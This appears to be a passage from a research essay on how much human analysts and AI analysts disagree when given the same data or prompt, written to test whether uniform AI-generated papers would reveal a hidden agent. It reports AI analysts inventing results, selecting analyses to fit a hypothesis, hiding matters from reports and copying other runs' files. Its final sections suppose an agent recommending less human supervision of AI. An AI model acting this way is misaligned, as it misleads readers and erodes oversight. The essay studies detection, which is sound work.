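Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same soccer records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives the teams' estimates as odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. The lowest estimate means that players with dark skin had slightly lower odds of a red card than other players, and the highest means that they had almost three times the odds. The coordination index for the 29 verdicts is 0.56, so two teams picked at random would agree only a little more often than if the verdicts had split evenly.

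Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study with brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions under risk. Seventy teams each answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. No two teams prepared the scans in the same way, and these choices influenced the conclusions, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

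In the most closely observed study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All the teams received the same international survey data and were guaranteed co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published. The 71 teams that produced numerical results submitted 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive.

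The teams' verdicts were just as divided. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 cases, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. The total is 89 because 16 teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration. The coordination index for those verdicts is 0.45.

Specialists in a single field disagree too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) summarises a study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024) in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data. Estimates varied between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis. A reader of one team's paper would see its margin of error, but would not know that another team's choices could have changed the estimate by about as much.

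### Where the human disagreement came from

Breznau and colleagues hoped that observing every step would explain far more of the spread in the teams' estimates than earlier studies had. They catalogued 166 decisions, such as which countries to include, and tried to predict the estimates from the 107 that at least three teams had made. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise, attitudes and beliefs explained at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. Even between the teams' overall results, 82% of the variance was unexplained.

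Unexplained variation isn't necessarily random. Breznau and colleagues also had a computer run 2,304 combinations of analytic choices, and 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance in those results. Since a program made every choice, much of the rest presumably came from choices interacting in ways the statistical summary didn't capture.

They concluded that researchers make hundreds of small choices without noticing. Huntington-Klein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 and again in 2025. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) notes that those studies traced many of the differences to how teams cleaned and prepared their data, steps that a published paper would often leave out. Teams could also draw different conclusions from similar results. In the immigration study, the share of a team's tests that backed its conclusion explained only about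 a third of the variation in conclusions.

Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between a team's results and its attitudes to immigration or its belief in the hypothesis. But Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau found that beliefs influenced results through eight particular choices. Teams that opposed immigration tended to measure it by the number of immigrants already in a country, and to use fewer countries and a single survey question. Teams that favoured immigration tended to measure it by yearly changes and to include more countries.

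The shift was small, though. When Alizadeh and colleagues divided the teams by attitude, the average estimate was −0.013 standard deviations for the anti-immigration third and −0.001 for the neutral third. So human researchers who share a political outlook would still produce widely scattered results on a question like this one. If a hundred generated papers nearly all agreed, a shared outlook among otherwise independent researchers would be a poor explanation.

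Some of the spread may come from teams answering different questions rather than disagreeing about the same one. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses, because teams could combine different measures of immigration with any of six policy areas. Immigration might affect support for housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. A fair baseline for generated papers has to allow for wide differences among human experts when the prompt leaves the exact question open, and should be narrower when the prompt specifies what to estimate.

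### AI analysts given the same questions

A language model can act as an AI analyst if software lets it open a dataset, write and run code, and report the results. Bertran and colleagues ran almost 5,000 such analyses, using four language models, three datasets and five sets of instructions. The datasets were the soccer records, data from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. The AI analysts used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their ideology. Every analysis had to estimate a quantity specified in advance, which removes much of the ambiguity that Engzell objected to.

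A separate AI system audited each run. In early trials, some AI analysts had invented results, and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, and their results still differed. On the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI directly on the soccer question. The researchers had Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, analyse the data 100 times and rate its conclusion each time from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Three data scientists rated the 29 original human reports on the same scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Scores were above 50 for 76% of the human reports and 86% of the AI reports. With only 29 human reports, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

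Alizadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison on the immigration question, with 20 runs each of Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The AI analysts' estimates broadly resembled those of 20 human teams drawn at random. The last column of this table applies the coordination index to the yes-or-no verdicts in both comparisons:

| Question and analysts | Verdicts supporting the hypothesis | Coordination index |
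|---|---|---|
| Soccer, human reports | 76% of 29 | 0.62 |
| Soccer, Codex | 86% of 100 | 0.76 |
| Immigration, human teams | 8 of 72 | 0.80 |
| Immigration, Codex | 3 of 20 | 0.73 |
| Immigration, Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 0.81 |

On immigration, the AI analysts agreed with one another about as much as the human teams did. Claude Code and Codex differ by a single verdict. The human figure of 0.80 is much higher than the 0.45 calculated earlier, although both describe the same study. Alizadeh and colleagues allowed only two answers and counted each team once, so a team that supported the hypothesis on just one measure of immigration probably counted as not supporting it. A careless choice of categories could therefore create or hide "excess agreement" larger than any difference between humans and AI in this table.

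Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on the finance study and had 150 runs of Claude Code test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock fund. For four of the six, the middle half of the estimates spanned more than three times the typical standard error, a measure of the statistical uncertainty in one estimate. Disagreement between the AI analysts was thus at least as important as the uncertainty each reported.

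More variation doesn't always make AI analysts more like people. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave human experts and a leading language model a data analysis task where the size of errors could be measured. The experts did better on average and varied less than the model. When a task has clearly better and worse answers, some of the variety in a model's output may be mistakes.

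### A control with shuffled data

Agreement among AI analysts could come from the data or from the model's prior expectations. To separate the two, Rewolinski and colleagues shuffle each column of a dataset independently, so a row that described one soccer player now combines that player's skin tone with somebody else's red cards. Every column keeps its original values, but any relationship between columns is gone, so a competent analyst should find no effect.

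They ran Codex 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data for each of eleven datasets, and made two checks. The first is whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The second is how much the scores on real and shuffled data overlap. If *f* describes how the scores are distributed in each case, the overlap is:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

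An overlap of 0 means the two sets of scores are separate, and an overlap of 1 means they have the same distribution. On the soccer question, the average score was 64 with real data and 23 with shuffled data, and the overlap was 0.05, so Codex was clearly responding to the data. On a question about class sizes in Californian schools, the average on real data was 56, but the overlap was 0.28, above the researchers' limit of 0.2. Someone who saw only the average would have mistaken this for a reliable yes. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both.

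The control also revealed plain errors. In one run on shuffled data about extramarital affairs, the tests gave no evidence of a relationship, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 (values below 0.05 usually count as significant), but Codex still gave the hypothesis a score of 80.

Shuffling could help explain agreement among research papers that draw on evidence in the prompt, although Rewolinski and colleagues did not use it to look for hidden authors. A user could scramble the evidence, draw another hundred papers and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the agreement came from something other than the evidence, such as general knowledge, a habit from training or an aim of the author's. Tight agreement alone would not distinguish these causes. The soccer scores were closer together on the shuffled data (a standard deviation of 5) than on the real data (10), presumably because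 "no effect" was the obvious answer.

### Changing the prompt or the model

The proposed check for a hidden author uses one model and one prompt, while most of the AI experiments combine several of each. Cui and Alexander tested each combination separately. They gave six language models a messy set of records on government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, and asked whether departments that make more appointments also reappoint people at a different rate. They used two ways of prompting and four temperatures (a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens), and ran each of the 48 combinations of model, prompting method and temperature ten times.

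Runs with the same prompt and settings gave different results, even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most probable token. The estimated relationship varied in size and direction, mainly because the models sorted records differently, treated missing values differently or left out different files. Most runs still found no significant relationship, as the human analysis had.

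Small changes to the prompt also seem to have little effect. Rewolinski and colleagues divided their 100 runs among five prompt variants, including one that told Codex the answer was probably yes and one that told it the answer was probably no. The choice of variant explained only about 2.5% of the variance in scores.

Telling an AI analyst what to look for had a much larger effect. Bertran and colleagues wrote five sets of instructions, which they call personas. One was neutral, one expressed doubt about the hypothesis and one expressed confidence in it. The other two told the AI analyst to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme one made this the overriding goal. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher with the most extreme persona than with the doubtful one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming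 trial. The difference between the doubtful and confident personas was modest, much like the effect of prior beliefs on human teams.

The most extreme persona comes closest to a hidden author in these experiments, because a line in its instructions told the AI analyst not to mention something in its report. The auditor rejected 57% of that persona's runs, compared with 23% of neutral ones. Auditing therefore helps somewhat, but the auditor could read each run's full record, including the code and intermediate results, and a reader with only the finished papers would probably catch fewer.

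Alizadeh and colleagues found the same contrast between beliefs and instructions. Telling the AI analysts that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy left the average estimates almost unchanged. Asking them to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis raised Claude Code's supporting verdicts from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, again with little change in the estimates. Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out any rule for what would count as support and then concluding that the mixed results supported the hypothesis. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

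The coordination index for Claude Code is 0.81 in both conditions, because an eighteen-to-two split gives the same value whichever side has the eighteen. Anyone who measured only agreement would have missed an instruction that reversed the conclusion. Users of the index also need to check which conclusion the papers agree on.

Another experiment on the immigration data found a larger effect of beliefs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts personas with different beliefs and reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams of different ideologies, across 42 teams. Differences in set-up may explain why this result conflicts with that of Alizadeh and colleagues. According to Balaji and colleagues, Miao and colleagues showed their AI analysts examples of analyses that varied along seven listed choices. Having such a list may make it easier for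 an AI analyst to pick the options that suit its belief.

Showing AI analysts one another's work can have an even stronger effect. After Gao and Xiao's AI analysts saw the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates within the measures they converged on shrank by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. Of the AI analysts that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without proper isolation, some AI analysts found and copied other runs' files.

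Combining papers from different models can make them look far more varied than any one model's output. To measure market efficiency, 87 of 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, a standard statistic, and all 50 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 used another, the variance ratio. If the remaining 13 Sonnet runs also used the variance ratio, the coordination index for this choice is 0.77 within Sonnet and 1 within Opus, but 0.51 for all 150 runs together. The combined figure is close to the 0.5 that an even split between the two statistics would give, even though each model had a strong preference.

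Human many-analyst studies also pool results from different people, and unless each person repeats the analysis, they can't separate differences between researchers from each researcher's own inconsistency. They are still the right comparison for a prompt that asks for papers by human experts in general, because different runs should then represent different people. A model that makes nearly the same choice on every run isn't reproducing that variety, whatever the reason.

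### The same spread in a different shape

Two sets of analyses can have the same average score and standard deviation but very different distributions. If half the analyses score 40 and half score 70, the average is 55 and the standard deviation is 15. Scores spread evenly from 29 to 81 have the same average and standard deviation.

On the soccer question, Rewolinski and colleagues found that the scores for Codex's reports formed two tight clusters, around 70 and around 40, while the scores for the human reports were more evenly spread. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, because averaging three people's ratings tends to produce in-between scores, whereas Codex rated each of its own reports once. But Cui and Alexander also found clusters in their estimates, which involved no rating scale, and linked the clusters to a few choices in preparing the data.

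Gao and Xiao could often trace disagreement to one choice. AI analysts that measured trading volume in dollars found it growing by about 6% a year, and those that counted shares found it shrinking by about 5%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. Among AI analysts that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most a quarter of a percentage point. In the human immigration study, all the recorded design decisions together explained less than 3% of the variance. The studies addressed different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AI analysts may disagree because of a few major choices, while disagreement among human analysts also comes from many minor ones.

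Alizadeh and colleagues had human and AI analyses of the same question, and the picture there is mixed. They listed 174 possible decisions and compared every pair of analyses by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of decisions that both analyses made divided by the number that at least one of them made:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Codex analyses were more alike than human ones, with a typical similarity of 0.70 compared with about 0.45. Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human ones.

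The typical similarity between analyses hid a difference in the size of groups of exact duplicates. About a third of the human analyses and a third of the Claude Code analyses had at least one exact duplicate. The largest group of identical analyses had three members for the human teams, 18 for Claude Code, and 17 for Codex. Many of the AI duplicates were repeated checks on one preferred analysis, so a group of 18 doesn't mean that 18 separate runs chose the same analysis. Both AI systems also rarely included Eastern European countries, while a quarter of the human teams included them.

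Balaji and colleagues tried to map the choices without a predefined list. Their software, ForkSCOPE, uses language models to find decisions in the code of each analysis and group them into forks, which are questions with several possible answers from which an analyst must pick one. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses and to the 19 original human analyses with usable code. It found 317 forks, most of which came up in few analyses.

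Only 17 forks were both common and contested. A fork counted as contested if its effective number of options, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, was above 1.5. This number is almost exactly one divided by the coordination index. Those 17 forks predicted about 26% of the variance in verdicts on analyses the researchers had held back, but only 3% of the variance in effect size. So AI disagreement can't always be traced to a few large choices either. Adding the human analyses barely changed the map, but they were only 19 of the 223, too few to change it much. Balaji and colleagues say the human set is also too small to show which choices people and AI each favour.

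In their comparison of code with written reports, the AI reports described only about 64% of the decisions in the code, and the human reports about 53%. Someone who compares a hundred papers may therefore miss a third or more of the choices behind them, including some of the small data-preparation steps that cause so much human disagreement. Asking for the code with each paper would make the comparison much more informative.

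Human disagreement, then, typically has a long tail of minor choices, few exact copies and some support for every common method. AI analysts can match its overall spread while leaving out whole methods. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's AI analysts estimated change by fitting a trend line. In the human finance study, 58% of teams had calculated relative changes instead, and no AI analyst did. If human analysts choose that method 58% of the time, the probability that 150 independent ones would all avoid it is:

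$$0.42^{150}\approx 3\times 10^{-57}$$

A test with only human teams as its baseline would have ruled out human authors with near certainty. Yet these were ordinary Claude models doing an ordinary task, and nothing suggests that any of them had a hidden aim. Gao and Xiao point out that they asked the models for an average change per year, which favours a trend line. Shared training may explain the rest of the agreement.

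A baseline for detecting a hidden agent therefore needs ordinary language model runs as well as human work. The model runs are much easier to get. Gao and Xiao's entire experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human finance study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work in total. Including another company's model in the baseline would help reveal one model's peculiarities, but it would not reproduce the variety found in human work. In the immigration study, the typical similarity between Codex and Claude Code analyses was 0.55, compared with 0.45 between Codex and the human teams and 0.38 between Claude Code and the human teams.

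## Do a model's ideas and prose repeat more than those of many human authors?

A dataset limits what a competent analyst can conclude from it, but much of a research paper is not constrained in this way. The author chooses which gap in the literature to address, what to propose and how to phrase it, and independent human authors would probably differ widely in these choices. Before treating agreement on them as a sign of a hidden author, a reader needs to know how often ordinary language models repeat themselves when the task doesn't require it.

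### Fifty answers to an open question

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 requests with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They drew 50 answers to each request from each model and averaged the cosine similarity over every pair within each set of 50. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of the sets, while answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

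Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases in their blurbs for phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto.

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the answers from 43 of the models. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically score about 0.7. The share of these pairs scoring above 0.8 was 20% when a language model decided which ideas were different and 32% when a clustering algorithm did. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

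Some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of same-prompt pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The overlap between models was also only partial. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that those 50 would come from one model if the models never overlapped, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

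Neither group has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers, but dropped the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues say their random pairs only give a sense of the scale. Their study shows that models repeat themselves a lot on open questions, but it doesn't show that people would repeat one another less.

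### Time is a river

The best-known example from the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request 50 times with each of 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, label what each of the 750 answers compared time to.

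| Time compared to | Share of 750 answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |
| Currency | 4.1% |
| Train | 4.1% |

Thirty other metaphors, including a glacier and a candle, each appeared in fewer than 3% of answers. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used the river. Two of those answers picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time, so the coordination index is at least 0.72. In the original study's data, the river appeared in 90% of answers and weaving in only 3%, so the pattern is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

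The answers came from the models of three competing companies, so the repeated comparison of time to a river need not point to a single author. People have made the same comparison since at least Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the models may be reproducing a human habit. People asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" would also give many identical answers.

Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics tested, so most prompts should produce less agreement than this. For the newer models, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of about 0.8 across all twelve topics, close to the original result.

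Asking for originality reduced repetition somewhat. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose from about 3.3 to 4, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### Research ideas from the same reading

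Language models' research ideas can be compared with those that thousands of human authors have already published. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked each for one new idea.

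Another language model labelled every idea, human or generated, by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of contribution it made. Its labels closely matched two of the researchers' labels on 150 papers.

Only 12% of the human ideas started from a "bridge", the claim that separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence ought to be connected, compared with 47% to 64% for the nine models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of human ideas and 23% to 39% of generated ones. Two ideas drawn at random would both be bridges about 1.5% of the time if they came from human authors, and 22% to 41% of the time if they came from a single model.

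Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models and found their ideas formulaic. When each idea was reduced to one sentence, the main action was to integrate things in 34% of the generated ideas and 2% of the human ones. Replacing one specific component was the main action in 9% of the human ideas and 1% of the generated ones. Given the same reading, the two models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea.

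Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the share of bridge ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts didn't bring their ideas closer to the human ones either.

The task may explain part of the difference. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages ideas that connect those papers, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they reworded the prompt. Human authors can also draw on failed experiments and colleagues' advice. The human ideas had all passed peer review, while nobody had filtered the generated ones.

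Each model gave only one idea per reading list, so the study measures a habit across thousands of topics and doesn't show how much a hundred ideas from the same reading list would vary. Still, if a hundred generated papers on AI monitoring all proposed to unify two existing approaches, a reader should first suspect this habit.

### Product ideas from separate sessions

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, repeated a single request many times, though for consumer products instead of research. The human ideas came from 50 business students who proposed products costing $50 or less for college students in 2021, before chatbots were widely available. GPT-4 received the same prompt.

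Pairs of student ideas had an average similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for pairs of GPT-4 ideas. To check whether wording explained the gap, the researchers had a language model rewrite all the ideas. At least 80% of the gap remained, so GPT-4 was mostly repeating products, not just phrases.

They then reanalysed data from three earlier studies. In all five resulting datasets, the AI ideas were more alike than the human ones:

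| Task | Average similarity, human ideas | Average similarity, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Problems to solve through reuse and recycling | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Solutions to those problems | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Consequences of a hypothetical event | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Alternative uses for everyday objects | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The method of drawing the ideas mattered a great deal. Terwiesch and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-4o, scoring each set of 100 ideas by its diversity, which is one minus the average similarity:

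| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, with a random persona in each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, with a random design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, many ideas per session | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

The last row is closest to the proposed check for a hidden author. A model that has its earlier ideas in context can avoid repeating them, but in fresh sessions it tends to produce the most probable ideas again. A baseline built from a single long list of ideas would therefore overstate the variety to expect from separate samples, and a normal set of those samples might look suspiciously uniform.

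Giving the model random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, made its ideas almost as varied as the students'. This suggests that much of the missing variety is due to the prompt, since a model given the same short prompt fifty times has the same starting point each time, while fifty students draw on different experiences. But in the data on reuse and recycling, the ideas were more alike with random personas than without them in all four comparisons.

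Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave a diversity score of 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students'. This result fits poorly with the strong similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues reported. The two studies used different tasks and embeddings, and each model in the mixture wrote its ideas in long batches, which increases variety even without mixing.

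Drawing more samples narrowed the gaps between the students' ideas and GPT-4o's only slowly. As the number of generated ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest generated one fell from 0.55 to 0.48. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Some human ideas may have no close match however many samples a user draws. Similarly, none of the 150 AI analysts in the finance experiment chose a method that most human teams had used.

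Some of the agreement is probably due to the quality of the ideas. Potential customers said they were more likely to buy GPT-4's products than the students', and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. The further a student's idea was from any GPT-4 idea, the lower its rating tended to be. If models tend to produce ideas that people like, their ideas will overlap for that reason alone.

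All the models in this study date from early 2025 or before. Most of the later ones gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newest, gave the least varied ideas of all.

### One voice across genres and roles

Two papers can make different proposals in the same style, so style should be examined separately from ideas. Stylometry measures style by counting features such as function words ("the", "of", "not"), which depend little on the topic. Scholars use it to settle disputes over authorship, so it seems well suited to finding one author behind many papers.

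Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested an early model, ChatGPT-3.5. They used the frequencies of 27 function words to compare 50 human-written college essays and 50 human-written Wikipedia entries with generated texts on the same topics. The human essays differed clearly from the human encyclopedia entries. With one set of prompts, ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable on the dimension that best separated the texts, and with another set they differed less than the human ones did. All the generated texts were closer to one another than to the human texts.

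So ChatGPT had a recognisable style that carried over from one genre to another, but within each genre its texts varied about as much as texts by many different people. On the first dimension, the middle half of the essays spanned 1.23 units for ChatGPT and 1.62 for the human authors. On the second, it spanned 2.07 units for ChatGPT and 1.63 for the human authors. The position of ChatGPT's texts on these dimensions distinguished them from the human ones, but a measure of spread would not have revealed that a single model wrote all the essays.

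A consistent style may also be common to language models in general rather than specific to one author. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from many genres and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. Most models changed the style in the same directions, for example towards denser information and more explicit references. Models from the same company often weren't the most similar to each other, and changing the temperature had no systematic effect.

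Instructions about a model's role can change its style considerably. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction to continue the text and with the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short instruction. This compares only two sets of instructions, so it is weak evidence about whether a model writes differently as a soil scientist than as an economist.

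Genre also affects how recognisable a model's style is. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that simply continues text, and found that the two differed mainly in fiction, while journalism and academic writing stayed relatively stable. A generated research paper may therefore have a fairly normal style even when the same model's stories would be easy to recognise.

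### How post-training reduces variety

The clearest evidence on causes comes from OLMo, a model whose developers have released versions from each stage of its training. *Narrative Flattening* compared the base model with three later versions. The first had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The second had also undergone preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable. The third had also undergone reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a program's check of each answer.

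Each version continued stories from *The New Yorker*. The researchers measured how much style varied from story to story, and also how much it varied among five continuations of the same opening:

| Version of the model | Variation between stories (human authors = 1) | Variation between continuations of one opening (base model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.83 |
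| After preference optimisation | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.43 |

By the end, the model's style varied about half as much between stories as the human authors' did. For simpler features, such as comma frequency and average word length, the ratio was 0.73. The last column is more relevant to resampling because the opening stays fixed, and the largest drop in that column came with preference optimisation.

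The base model didn't match human variety either, because its style varied far more than human writing does. Part of the excess came from its shorter continuations, which make the measurement noisier. When *Narrative Flattening* used the same number of sentences from each continuation, the base model's variation between stories fell to 2.5 times the human level, and the final model's fell to 0.29 times.

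Some of the narrowing came from prompting rather than training. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, adding a plain instruction to the base model's prompt reduced its variation from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. The final model's variation was lower, at 0.37 times the human level. In two collections of non-professional fiction, the added instruction made little difference, but the final model again varied much less than the human authors.

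Post-training also made the model adapt less to the text it was continuing. The human stories in *The New Yorker* differed greatly in style from those in the other collections, but the final model's continuations had almost the same style whichever collection the opening came from. A shared voice across a hundred papers on different subjects would fit this pattern.

Results for other base models are similar. Milička and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 imitated English styles best of all the models they tested. Its continuations differed from the real ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differed from each other. *Narrative Flattening* also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Emotional intensity fell after post-training in every comparison, but stylistic variety fell less consistently.

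These comparisons show when variety falls but don't establish the cause. *Narrative Flattening* suggests that the people who rank answers may reward conventional writing, or that the example answers may contain too much task-oriented prose. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect of such a preference could be. Suppose a base model compares time to a river half the time and to each of five other things 10% of the time. Now suppose training favours familiar answers in a way that squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1:

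$$P(\text{river})=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+5\times 0.1^2}\approx 0.83$$

The coordination index rises from 0.30 to 0.70, so the model's samples now agree more than twice as often, though its most common answer hasn't changed and it has acquired no new aim.

If the Assistant's voice persists across roles, it could also make papers sound alike even when they report different findings. Agreement between different companies' models needs a further explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may use overlapping data, or that some models may have learned from text that other models generated. Human writing alone may explain the river example.

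The comparisons of base and post-trained models cover fiction and general prose, and Chen and colleagues didn't test base models on research ideas. It is therefore unclear how much of the preference for bridges comes from post-training.

### Sameness that needs no hidden agent

Suppose a hundred papers on AI monitoring all begin by complaining that two literatures have developed separately. They all propose a unified framework, compare monitoring to an immune system and use the same polished voice. Ordinary models have these habits, or close equivalents. A hidden agent might write this way too, but the papers would probably look much the same without one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the agreement is almost no evidence of a hidden agent.

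Agreement on the main recommendation is weak evidence of an unintended author if the recommendation is popular or obvious. Fresh sessions tend to return a model's most probable idea, which may be the most probable because it is good.

Ordinary models also repeat odd, specific details, so these may be no more revealing than other kinds of repetition. When Terwiesch and colleagues looked at why o3-mini's product ideas were so alike, they found that a disproportionate number were desk organisers. After they had GPT-4o make its ideas bolder in two rounds, many of the products had scents. A repeated detail would be more worrying if ordinary models didn't produce it from the same prompt and if it would benefit some agent at the reader's expense, as when every monitoring plan exempts the same AI system from review.

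## Would a single hidden agent agree with itself?

The proposed check assumes that one agent writing a hundred papers would repeat itself more than a hundred independent researchers would. This is a reasonable guess about recommendations that affect the agent's aims, although even those could vary, and a weaker one about the rest of a paper.

### Different methods, one policy

Suppose a user asks ten times for an expert's paper on whether a company should let its AI systems install their own software updates without a person's approval. Each paper uses a different method, such as surveying engineers, analysing past outages or building a cost model, but all ten recommend letting the systems update without approval. The coordination index is 0 for the methods and 1 for the recommendations.

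An agent that wanted less human supervision of AI systems could easily produce this pattern, because it would have reason to care about the recommendation but little reason to care about the method. Its beliefs would favor the same recommendation as its aims. If it thought human approval rarely caught a fault, that belief would affect both its survey questions and its cost model.

The strength of this evidence depends on what human experts would have written. If they were evenly divided, ten independent papers would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all recommending automatic approval, so an agent that always recommends it would make the result about a thousand times as likely. If nine in ten experts favoured automatic approval, all ten papers would recommend it 35% of the time, and the same agent would make the result less than three times as likely.

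An agent's aims may also make a recommendation more likely without making it certain. If they raised the chance of recommending automatic approval from 50% to 70%, about seven papers in ten would recommend it. But if experts were evenly divided, at least seven of ten papers by them would also recommend it 17% of the time. The difference would be clearer in a hundred papers, where about 70 of the agent's would recommend automatic approval, compared with 50, plus or minus 5, of the experts'.

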